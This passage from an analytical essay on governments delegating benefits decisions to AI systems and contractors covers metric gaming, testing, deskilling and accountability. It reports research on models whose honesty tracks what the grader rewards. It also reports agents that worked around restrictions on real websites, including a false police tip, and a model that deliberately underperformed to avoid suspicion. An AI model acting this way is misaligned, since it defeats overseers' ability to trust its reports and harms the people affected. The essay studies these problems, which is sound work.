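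Language models have made some progress on this since 2019. Because they learn from human writing, a current model would almost certainly recognise that nobody wants the vase broken. It is less clear that it would act on that knowledge after training that rewards it for moving boxes.

### Models that learn to please their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot reveal this, because a model that follows its developer's wishes behaves the same as one that follows its grader whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

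The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which a grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

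| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version, so it was not simply less honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

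Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. They assigned conflicting preferences to the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law, and measured which the model followed in 14 coding evaluations. The grader's influence grew during training, while the relative influence of the other three changed little. The increase was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

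These versions of o3 had no safety training, and almost all the tests involved code. The results show that reinforcement learning can make a model depend on its grader, but not that a product a benefits agency could buy does so. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failure to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested that.

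Researchers are starting to work out when such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Guessing what the grader checks is one such strategy because it helps with almost every task, whereas knowledge of disability rules helps only with disability claims. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model.

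If the prediction is right, a common remedy will be less effective. When a model learns a shortcut, developers usually add training examples in which the shortcut fails. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new examples too.

### Real work compared with benchmarks

If training favours work that is easy to score, models should do better on benchmarks than in jobs where somebody has to judge the result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this at the research group Epoch AI. They gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two leading models averaged 65 percent.

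*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported a further round in November with six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An agency that chose between them by benchmark would have missed this 17-point difference.

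In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a concern for any agency that plans to have one AI system check another.

The results fit the idea that training neglects what is hard to score, but they do not establish it. Epoch's tasks may be harder than benchmark tasks, or depend more on knowing the organisation. The standard was also demanding, and an agency would need to compare a model with its own officials' actual work, which is not always good. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

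### A benefits office with a good dashboard

Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to decide disability claims and scores it on its speed and on how often it agrees with officials' decisions on a set of old claims. The supplier then adjusts the system to improve both scores. It might retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, or try several versions and keep the one that scores best. The scores therefore shape the system even if the supplier never trains the model on them.

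Of every 1,000 new claims, 900 arrive with a complete file. The other 100 lack a hospital record, and 60 of those claimants would qualify if someone obtained it. A careful version of the system requests the record and waits for it, so these claims take 21 days instead of one. A fast version decides without the record and refuses all 100 for lack of evidence. In this example, both versions get 5 percent of complete files wrong, and the officials' old decisions were all correct.

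| | Careful version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to decision | 3 days | 1 day |
| Agreement with old decisions | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 new claims | 50 | 105 |
| Wrong decisions among the 100 incomplete claims | 5 | 60 |

The fast version makes more than twice as many mistakes, but it looks better on the dashboard, which shows only the first two rows. The agreement score doesn't reveal the difference between the versions because the old files used in the test are complete. Officials had tracked down the missing records years earlier and added them, so the test can't show whether the system would have asked for them.

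The people who lose out are those whose files tend to have gaps, perhaps because they have moved house or attended several clinics. Refusing their claims can even improve the figures, because a claimant who gets the missing record herself and applies again adds two quick decisions to the dashboard.

Some of the officials' old decisions would be wrong, and that harms a second group. Suppose officials used to dismiss back pain that did not show on a scan. A system that correctly granted such a claim would lose marks for disagreeing with them. People with rare conditions are also at risk, because so few of them appear in the test. If five of 1,000 old claims involved a rare disease, a system that got all five wrong would lose only half a percentage point.

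The agency could add a third measure, such as how often the system requests records. That would detect the fast version, but it would also reward a system for requesting records it did not need.

### AI agents that exceed their mandate

Contract theorists mostly worry that an agent will do too little of what the principal wants. An AI agent can also do things that nobody authorised. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal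 evaluations.

Training that rewards finished tasks could produce this behaviour, because a restriction then becomes another obstacle to the reward. The o3 versions that broke their promise to a supervisor did something similar in the laboratory. This explanation for the website incidents is plausible but not established.

In the benefits office, a contractor on a flat fee who could not get a hospital record would have little reason to keep trying. An AI agent might persist by searching another department's database that it happened to have access to, or by signing a request in the claimant's name. This might help her, but the agency would have used her private data or her signature without permission.

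Human contractors also overreach, but often to charge for more work, so the agency may notice it on the invoice. An AI agent's extra steps may add only a few cents to the bill. Stronger incentives to finish the job would probably make overreach worse. The agency would do better to limit which systems the AI agent can access and require it to pass blocked cases to an official.

### Why an AI system is easier to test than a contractor

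An agency can test an AI system by submitting one claim a thousand times, changing only the claimant's address, and comparing the decisions. This would not work with a human caseworker, who would remember the claim by the second or third time. In Arizona, Norton's auditors could not make a similar comparison of care because they could not send the same patient to all five nonprofits.

The agency could catch the fast version in the same way if it has staff who can design the test. It would take old claims, remove one hospital record from each, and count how often the system requests the missing record. The careful version would usually request it, unlike the fast version.

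Large tests can also detect small changes. With 2,000 claims for each version instead of 200, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 87 percent would be about three times the typical chance variation. The agency would need fewer claims if it gave both versions the same ones, because neither could score higher by getting easier claims. The agency can also log everything the system reads and sends, whereas a contractor's staff record only part of what they do.

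Wuttke and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that AI makes monitoring harder, because even technically trained administrators struggle to interpret how a system reaches its decisions. That is a serious problem for a claimant who wants to know why they were refused. It matters less for measuring how often the system is wrong, which requires only its decisions and a reliable set of correct answers.

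### Where testing fails

Testing reveals only the faults that somebody thought to look for. The test with missing records seems obvious once someone has described the problem, but an agency whose officials had always given it complete files might never think of it.

A good result also applies only to the version that the agency tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common a behaviour is. Its developers could predict the change better by combining how often the behaviour appeared before that training with how much better than average it scored. In their formula, training reinforces a behaviour in proportion to both. A shortcut that appears in one attempt in a hundred is therefore reinforced only weakly at first, but more strongly as it becomes more common, as long as it still scores above average. An agency could test an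 early version, find almost no sign of the shortcut, and then receive an update in which it is routine.

The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

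Contractors also behave better on inspection day, so inspectors turn up unannounced. An agency can do the same with an AI system by hiding test claims among the real ones. This is fairly easy if the system only recommends a decision. It is harder with an AI agent that contacts hospitals and starts payments, because the agency would have to build a convincing imitation of each service the agent uses.

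Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the log can leave out something that affected the result. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about one. Someone also has to read the logs. Philadelphia's police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip, even though the company was testing its own model.

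### Remedies for a system with no motive

An agency may find the same pattern of wrong refusals whether a contractor or an AI system made them, but it cannot correct both in the same way. A financial penalty gives a contractor a reason to take more care, but it improves an AI system only if the supplier can find and fix the fault. An honest supplier might not know that its system had stopped asking for hospital records.

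Holmström and Milgrom's flat salary has a rough equivalent in AI training. Developers can limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its starting point, so that it keeps more of what it learned from human writing. They usually have to accept a lower score on the measured task, just as an employer who pays a flat salary accepts less of the measured output. An agency can apply the same idea when it buys a system. It could set a minimum standard for speed and agreement, then choose among the versions that pass by having experienced officials read a sample of cases in full, including some that arrived with records missing.

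## How agencies lose the expertise to judge delegated work

An experienced official who reads a sample of disability claims decided by an AI system may notice that the system has stopped requesting hospital records. She would recognize this because she has decided thousands of claims herself and knows when a file has too little evidence. If the system decides most claims from now on, her successors will not have that experience.

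Losing expertise tends to lead to further loss. Staff who no longer do the work get worse at it. The most experienced leave or retire, and the agency sees little reason to replace them. The people who remain write vaguer specifications for the next contract and miss more faults in what the supplier delivers. When the results disappoint, the agency buys more help, such as a consultant to write the specification or a second AI system to check the first, which leaves staff with even less work to learn from.

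An agency can enter this loop at any point. In the usual hollow state account, the agency contracts out the work first and then loses its experts. But a budget cut can also remove the experts first, and the agency then buys whatever it can to replace them.

### Why checking work depends on having done it

Some work is easy to judge without knowing how to do it, as when a diner who can't cook can tell that a meal is bad. But a letter wrongly refusing a disability benefit can be as clear and well written as a correct refusal, so somebody has to work through the claim to find out whether the decision was right.

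In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked people who knew the subject to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most started by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. Some suggested the quicker approach of looking at tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the system to do worse. But a reviewer probably needs some grading experience to know which tests to look at.

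Much of this experience is not in any rule book. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Many of these adjudicators had built personal "question banks", which they searched and adapted when they needed more facts from a claimant or employer. The paper also mentions an adjudicator in California who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years.

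Managers may also have useful knowledge, even if nobody thinks of it as expertise. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomized whether analysts received lists of cases drawn up by their managers or by an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm drew up the lists. The managers apparently knew something about allocating cases that the algorithm did not take into account.

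An agency may not notice that it is losing such knowledge, because good output keeps arriving. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, argues that the loss becomes apparent only when somebody has to explain, repair or refuse the system, and by then the people who would do this may be out of practice. Yao does not think people need to keep every skill. A doctor can let a computer calculate a risk score, but she has to know enough to spot an implausible number.

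### What road building shows about in-house expertise

Yao's argument is conceptual. The best measurements of what in-house expertise is worth come from road building. US state transportation departments usually hire private firms to build and repair roads, while their own engineers plan the projects, invite bids and supervise the work. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) surveyed 123 procurement officials across all 50 states, along with 211 contractors, and compared their answers with the cost of 250 resurfacing projects, five from each state.

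States with one standard deviation more highway staff per resident, a typical difference between states, had 16 percent lower costs per mile. Costs were almost 20 percent higher in states where reported consultant costs were one standard deviation higher.

Both results are correlations, as Liscow and colleagues acknowledge. A state with complicated projects might hire more consultants and also pay more for the work, even if the consultants saved it money. The consultant figure also reflects how much respondents thought consultants raised costs, not how often the state used them. Response rates were low, and in 12 states only one official answered.

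The survey gives some support to each step of the loop. Almost 90 percent of the officials said their department was understaffed, and state highway employment fell by about 20 percent between 1997 and 2020 while total state employment rose. Officials and contractors said that departments used more consultants because good employees had retired or left. They blamed vague project plans on consultants and on engineers who lacked time or experience. A contractor who cannot tell what a plan requires will bid higher to cover the risk, and any later change to the plan requires an expensive renegotiation. But the survey did not follow any single department through these steps over time.

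California's records show which engineers worked on each project, so researchers can compare project costs across engineers. Replacing a construction supervising engineer at the 95th percentile of cost with a median one would reduce the cost of a resurfacing project by 5.3 percent, or about $220,000, according to an early analysis in Brookings' *Why does building and maintaining highways in the US cost so much* (2024).

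*State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, makes that figure look less secure. It measured an engineer's quality by how much more he or she earned than the job title and year would predict. By this measure, the quality of the construction engineer had no clear link to total cost. However, having a project head at the 75th percentile of quality rather than the 25th was associated with 14 percent lower costs. The project head is in charge from the planning stage onwards, and decisions made during planning limit what anyone can save later. A good construction engineer therefore reduced total costs only when working with a good project head.

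If the same is true of AI, an agency that keeps staff to review a system's output but lets the supplier define the task may be keeping the less valuable part of its expertise.

The evidence that comes closest to showing cause and effect concerns retirements. Liscow and colleagues compared each California highway district with itself in other years, adjusting for statewide changes. When an extra 1 percent of a district's engineers retired, projects that began that year cost 4.3 percent more on average and took almost 12 days longer. Retirement dates depend partly on pension rules, which are unrelated to construction prices, so it is less likely that expensive projects caused the retirements or that something else caused both.

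Even so, retirements are not random. A district that loses an engineer also loses staff time as well as knowledge, so workload might explain some of the effect. *State Capacity and Clean Energy Investment* (Wright 2026) compared solar projects on either side of boundaries between US Army Corps of Engineers offices. Where an office had one standard deviation more unrelated work, projects were delayed by three to five months.

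A department does not have to do everything itself. In the Statecraft interview *What Is America's Infrastructure Cost Problem?*, Liscow says it would make no sense for New York to employ tunnelling experts for 30 years when it digs tunnels only occasionally. But it needs enough people to manage the experts it hires. He says Boston at one point had five people managing a rail project worth several billion dollars.

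### An illustration of how skill could fade

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate from data. Let K be the skill of an agency's staff at deciding disability claims, where 1 is the skill of officials who decide every claim themselves. Let s be the share of claims that staff still handle. Each year they keep 85 percent of their skill, and practice restores up to 15 points, depending on s:

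K(t+1) = 0.85K(t) + 0.15s

If staff handle every claim, K stays at 1. If AI takes over four-fifths of the claims, s is 0.2, and K falls to 0.88 after one year, about 0.56 after five and 0.36 after ten. In the long run it settles at 0.2, because in this model skill ends up equal to the share of work that staff do.

The agency could slow the decline by switching the system off for part of each year and having staff decide every claim. Doing this for one month a year would raise the average value of s to about 0.27, and three months would raise it to 0.4.

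| Manual casework each year | Skill after 5 years | Skill after 10 years | Long-run skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual fifth of claims | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| One month of all claims | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Three months of all claims | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

One month makes little difference. Three months helps more, but staff would then do twice as much casework as before, which uses up part of the saving that justified the system. Waiting until there is a problem would be worse. If the agency gave all the claims back to its staff after ten years without extra practice, their skill would be only about 0.71 five years later.

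The formula leaves out the loop, because s stays the same however weak the staff become. If the agency responded to their declining skill by halving their share of claims after year five, K would be 0.30 after ten years instead of 0.36. The formula also assumes that staff learn the same amount from every claim. Staff who kept only the hardest fifth might learn more from each one, but they would lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. Keeping a random fifth would avoid this, but some hard claims would then go to the system.

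### Experiments on skill loss from AI

Experiments suggest that people do worse without AI after relying on it, but most of these experiments cover minutes or weeks rather than years. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, and some could ask GPT-5 for help. Participants then attempted three more problems without AI. Those who had used it earlier solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent in the control group.

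That gap was probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who solved very few of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, instead used a pretest taken without AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71 percent against 77 percent.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not have caused the difference, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

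Two other experiments fit this pattern. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles. When AI help cost less to request, people requested more of it, and those who requested it did worse after the researchers removed it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested an assistant with feedback that encouraged people to think about when to rely on it. On a later test without AI, its users performed about as well as people who had never had AI help. Good design may therefore prevent the harm to people's skills without improving them.

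The skill of checking may suffer too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people used AI to help verify claims over several weeks. They were more accurate while they had the AI, but their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined from week to week.

Findings about people who spent ten minutes on fractions may not apply to an official with 20 years' experience. The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopies, before and after their hospitals introduced AI that helps find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When the doctors worked without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterward.

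*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections to that study. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, probably would have fallen significantly if the doctors had lost skill, but they did not. The study is a reason to monitor experienced staff, but it does not show that AI made the doctors worse.

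### How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

An agency might accept some loss of skill if its staff could still catch the system's mistakes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food stamps but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong.

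| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot helped caseworkers on average, even when it was often wrong. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds, because caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own followed it instead.

The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With the best chatbots, a caseworker who copied every suggestion would have scored at least 96 percent, 20 points above the actual average. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct still got only 65 percent right. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers may not have trusted the chatbot or may not have been able to tell how good it was. Someone who does not know the rules well enough will probably both follow bad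 advice and reject good advice.

These results can support an argument against human review. If a system is right 97 percent of the time, a reviewer who cannot spot its errors will do more harm than good. But somebody has to establish that accuracy rate and keep checking it as the rules change. In this experiment, two quality-control experts confirmed the answer to each question. An agency could perhaps manage with fewer people reviewing individual claims, but it would still need experts like these to write and update the answers used to check the system.

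Other professionals have also left an AI system's mistakes uncorrected:

- Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and labelled the score as either a person's or an AI system's. The experiment involved more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. They were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought it came from AI.
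- Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI system had misclassified. The physicians had information that contradicted the classifications but did not use it. In a second experiment, they did not realise that the treatment had no effect at all.
- Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of people reviewing the work of AI agents. Reviewers missed small errors with large consequences. A clearer display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

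Public officials do not always defer to a computer, though. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) ran a field experiment at public employment agencies. They gave caseworkers predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work, to direct effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way.

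In the Colorado trial, adjudicators did their own kind of work, preparing follow-up questions for real past claims either alone or with an AI system that suggested topics and drafted questions. Staff rated the system highly, and its results were much better than the historical records. But Magesh and colleagues found no improvement in quality or speed over adjudicators who worked without it in the same trial. The system may have made adjudicators more consistent with one another.

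An agency that relied on staff opinion or on a comparison with last year's cases would have concluded that the system worked. Colorado avoided this mistake because it had a team that could judge the quality of the questions and researchers who insisted on a control group.

### Staff losses that AI did not cause

Some US agencies have lost experienced staff for reasons unrelated to AI. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in October 2026. He said cutbacks had left the department without the staff or contract support to have a person check what its AI systems do.

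According to Will, Rojas wants AI agents to have "minimal privileges" and to run unsupervised only where an agency has a strong risk management framework, has analysed its networks and can monitor them continuously. These are sensible controls on what an agent can access, but they would not reveal whether an agent with the right permissions had wrongly refused a claim. Rojas works in IT and security, and his remarks do not show that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about farmers or food aid. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans in the loop.

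Losing technical staff can delay the services an agency provides. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) cut its workforce by 29 percent in 2025 and ended 144 contracts, about a fifth of them for IT. The Government Accountability Office heard from 20 organisations that deal with HUD, according to *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (Bracken, 2026). Local housing agencies and property managers said they had to wait for access to HUD's computer systems because fewer HUD staff had the technical knowledge and necessary permissions. One housing agency could not get into the payment system for three months after it hired a new director. It used its reserves to pay salaries and bills, and could not pay some contractors.

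HUD did not respond to GAO's requests for information, so this account comes from the organisations that depend on HUD. A HUD spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had cut a backlog of civil rights and fair housing cases by 46 percent.

Both departments lost staff to cuts before turning to AI to cope. Bracken reports that HUD is introducing an AI tool to review every spending choice by organisations that receive its grants, and HUD may have fewer people than before who could tell whether the tool's judgements are sensible. To find out how much expertise agencies lose because of AI itself, researchers would need to compare agencies that lost similar numbers of staff but adopted AI to different degrees.

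The two cases also differ from the usual hollow state account, in which expertise moves to a contractor. HUD ended contracts while it cut staff, and Rojas said his department was short of contract support too.

### Evidence that agencies can keep or build expertise

AI might change what agencies' experts do without reducing their number. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) examined employment records from US federal agencies between 2019 and 2024. In agencies with more of their staff in occupations that AI could affect, the share of routine jobs fell and the share of expert jobs grew. The paper describes this as "reallocation rather than displacement".

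The finding is encouraging, but it does not measure the effects of using AI. Each occupation has a fixed score for how much AI could affect it, so an agency's score changes only when its mix of staff changes. An agency could raise its score by replacing clerks with analysts, without buying any AI. The records also end in late 2024, before HUD's cuts and most of the recent growth in federal AI use.

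AI could also help to teach new staff. The company Nava had built a real chatbot for organisations like those the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment came from. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that AI-powered tools can improve accuracy, particularly for newer staff. Chen and Esposito work for Nava, although their co-authors are at Georgetown and Cornell. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* adds that the chatbot made complicated programmes easier to learn by summarising dense policy manuals in plain language. However, caseworkers tended to use it less over the course of a 14-week pilot.

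An AI system can also preserve some of what experienced people know. The Colorado researchers trained theirs on past claims, including the questions adjudicators had asked. A new adjudicator using it could draw on the habits of colleagues who retired before she arrived, instead of starting with an empty spreadsheet.

She might not learn from it, though. The Los Angeles experiment measured how well caseworkers answered while they could see the chatbot's suggestions, but it did not test what they knew afterwards. In the fractions experiments, people also did better while they had the AI, but they did worse once it was removed. A chatbot seems to need a different design to teach than to answer questions. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse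 on later work without it, but a version that guided them largely avoided this harm.

### Where the next experts will come from

When a state hands road planning to consultants, it loses engineers, but they remain in the country's workforce. Liscow told Statecraft that the number of civil engineers in government has been flat for the last quarter-century, while the number outside it has grown sharply. Consulting firms train junior engineers because they will need senior ones later. A state that wants the expertise back can at least try to hire engineers, although it may have to pay private-sector wages.

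AI can remove junior work from both agencies and contractors. Recruits at a benefits agency used to learn by summarising files and deciding simple claims, and recruits at a contractor learned in much the same way. If AI takes over those tasks everywhere, no employer will be training people by giving them routine work. That would limit the shift from routine to expert jobs in federal agencies, because some of today's experts presumably started in the routine jobs.

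There are signs of this in the private sector. A Stanford working paper found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *AI reprices public-sector knowledge work*, a Federal News Network commentary by the head of an AI consultancy, cites this finding and recommends that government keep hiring junior staff but have them spend less time on first drafts and more on evaluating what AI produces.

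That advice may put the steps in the wrong order, because people seem to need some experience of a task before they can judge how someone else does it. Under the formula for fading skill, a recruit who starts with no skill and handles every claim reaches a skill level of 0.56 after five years, while one who handles a fifth of the claims reaches 0.11 and can never get above 0.2. Training in how to use AI does not fill this gap. According to Will, the State Department gives new foreign service officers a module on which AI tools to use and how not to use them, but that does not replace practice in diplomacy.

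An agency could instead have recruits decide a share of claims before they see the system's answer, and then discuss any differences with an experienced official. The recruits would get practice, and the agency would get an independent check on the system. This would also help federal agencies meet their legal duty to keep some internal capability, which the section on reserved functions covers. But the claims used for training would take at least as much staff time as they did before the agency had AI, and the agency would have to start while it still employed someone who could tell which answer was right.

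## Who answers when delegated decisions go wrong

An agency can employ people who recognise a wrong decision and still have nobody who must answer for it. "Accountability" can mean four different things, and a woman who has wrongly lost a disability claim might want any of them:

- Someone gives reasons for the decision, in enough detail for her to dispute it.
- Someone takes the blame, and perhaps loses a job or an election.
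- Someone pays compensation for the harm, for example if she lost her home while she waited.
- Someone corrects the fault, both in her case and in the system that produced it.

Getting one of these does not guarantee the others. A minister can resign while the system keeps rejecting claims, and an agency can pay a settlement without explaining what happened.

A chain of contracts makes all four harder to get. The agency writes the refusal letter, but the integrator that configured the system may be the only one that knows how it reached its answer, and may treat the details as a trade secret. Each organisation can blame the next. The claimant has no contract with any supplier, so she cannot sue one for breach of contract. To correct the fault, the agency has to ask the integrator, which may have to ask the model developer. An agency may also fail to use its powers, as Arizona did when it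 never fined its nonprofits for missing reports.

### One wrong refusal and five parties

Suppose the claimant's file lacks a hospital record. The AI system used to request missing records, but since an update it has refused such claims for lack of evidence. An official confirms the refusal. The table shows what each party's position would typically be if this were a US federal benefit.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What she could sue it for |
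|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Average speed and agreement with old decisions | The choice of system, its targets and the final decision | The benefit itself, after an appeal, but usually not damages |
| Integrator | What the update changed, but perhaps not its effect on claims | The system's instructions, and testing before release | Possibly negligence |
| Cloud host | How much computing the system used | Whether the service ran | Very little, unless its own failure caused the refusal |
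| Model developer | How the model did on general tests, but nothing about her claim | The model's training, and when to withdraw old versions | Possibly a defective product, although the law on AI models is unsettled |
| Reviewing official | What the screen showed | Whether to confirm or override, in the time available | Almost nothing |

No one in the table has all the relevant information. The integrator knows about the update but does not track refusals. The agency sees the refusals but may not know about the update. The developer could have trained the model differently, but it never sees a claim.

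The agency is the only party the claimant can easily challenge. If she wins, she gets her benefit and back payments, but generally nothing for the harm the delay caused. In Schweiker v. Chilicky (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that people who had wrongly lost Social Security disability benefits could not sue the responsible officials for damages. The agency might recover some of its own costs from the integrator, but only if their contract required the system to request missing records. If the contract set targets only for speed and agreement with past decisions, the integrator may have met all of them.

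### The official who signs the refusal

The official is the easiest person to blame, although he may have had the least influence on the result. If he confirms 80 decisions in a seven-hour day, he has about five minutes for each.

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Niu's example is the lawyer in Mata v. Avianca (2023), who submitted a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The court punished the lawyer, and nothing happened to the supplier. This example seems weak because the lawyer could have looked up every case, as his job required, whereas the benefits official cannot look up a hospital record that nobody has requested.

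Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, explain why the arrangement is unfair to officials. Civil servants traditionally accept limits on their discretion and in return carry little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. A reviewer who is expected to approve what an AI system proposes also gives up discretion, but is still blamed when the decision is wrong. As the previous section showed, reviewers often miss errors even in experiments that give them the information they need, so an agency that relies on their signatures can expect some of them to sign bad decisions.

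Schmitz and Bryson argue that people who work with an AI system must be able to check that it is working correctly. For the benefits official, this would mean that the screen lists what is missing from the file, and that he can still meet his targets if he sends a claim back.

### Whether contracting out protects politicians

Contracting out may also help politicians avoid blame, but the experimental evidence is mixed. James, Jilke and colleagues (2015), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, asked 1,000 people about poorly maintained streets in England. They told some participants that local politicians managed the work, others that a unit inside the government did, and others that a private firm did it under contract. They didn't tell a fourth group who was in charge. People blamed the politicians less when an internal unit ran the service than when the politicians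 managed it themselves, but contracting to a private firm did not reduce blame.

Walker, James and colleagues (2024) reached a different result in a larger replication, *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*. They ran the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. Contracting out to a private firm did reduce blame, although the effects were typically weaker in East Asia.

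Politicians may also get more credit when services improve than blame when they decline. *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* reports a German experiment with 2,277 people. Participants held the service unit highly responsible whether the service improved or declined. They held mayors less responsible than the unit, but more responsible for improvements than for declines.

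The replication makes it more likely that contracts shift some blame. But these experiments used short descriptions of a service, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. None involved an AI supplier. The original English result also suggests that politicians can avoid blame without a contractor, so an agency that runs its own AI model might protect its minister just as well.

### Robodebt

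Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how all four kinds of accountability can fail inside a government. The scheme used automation to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on it in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the Commission's account.

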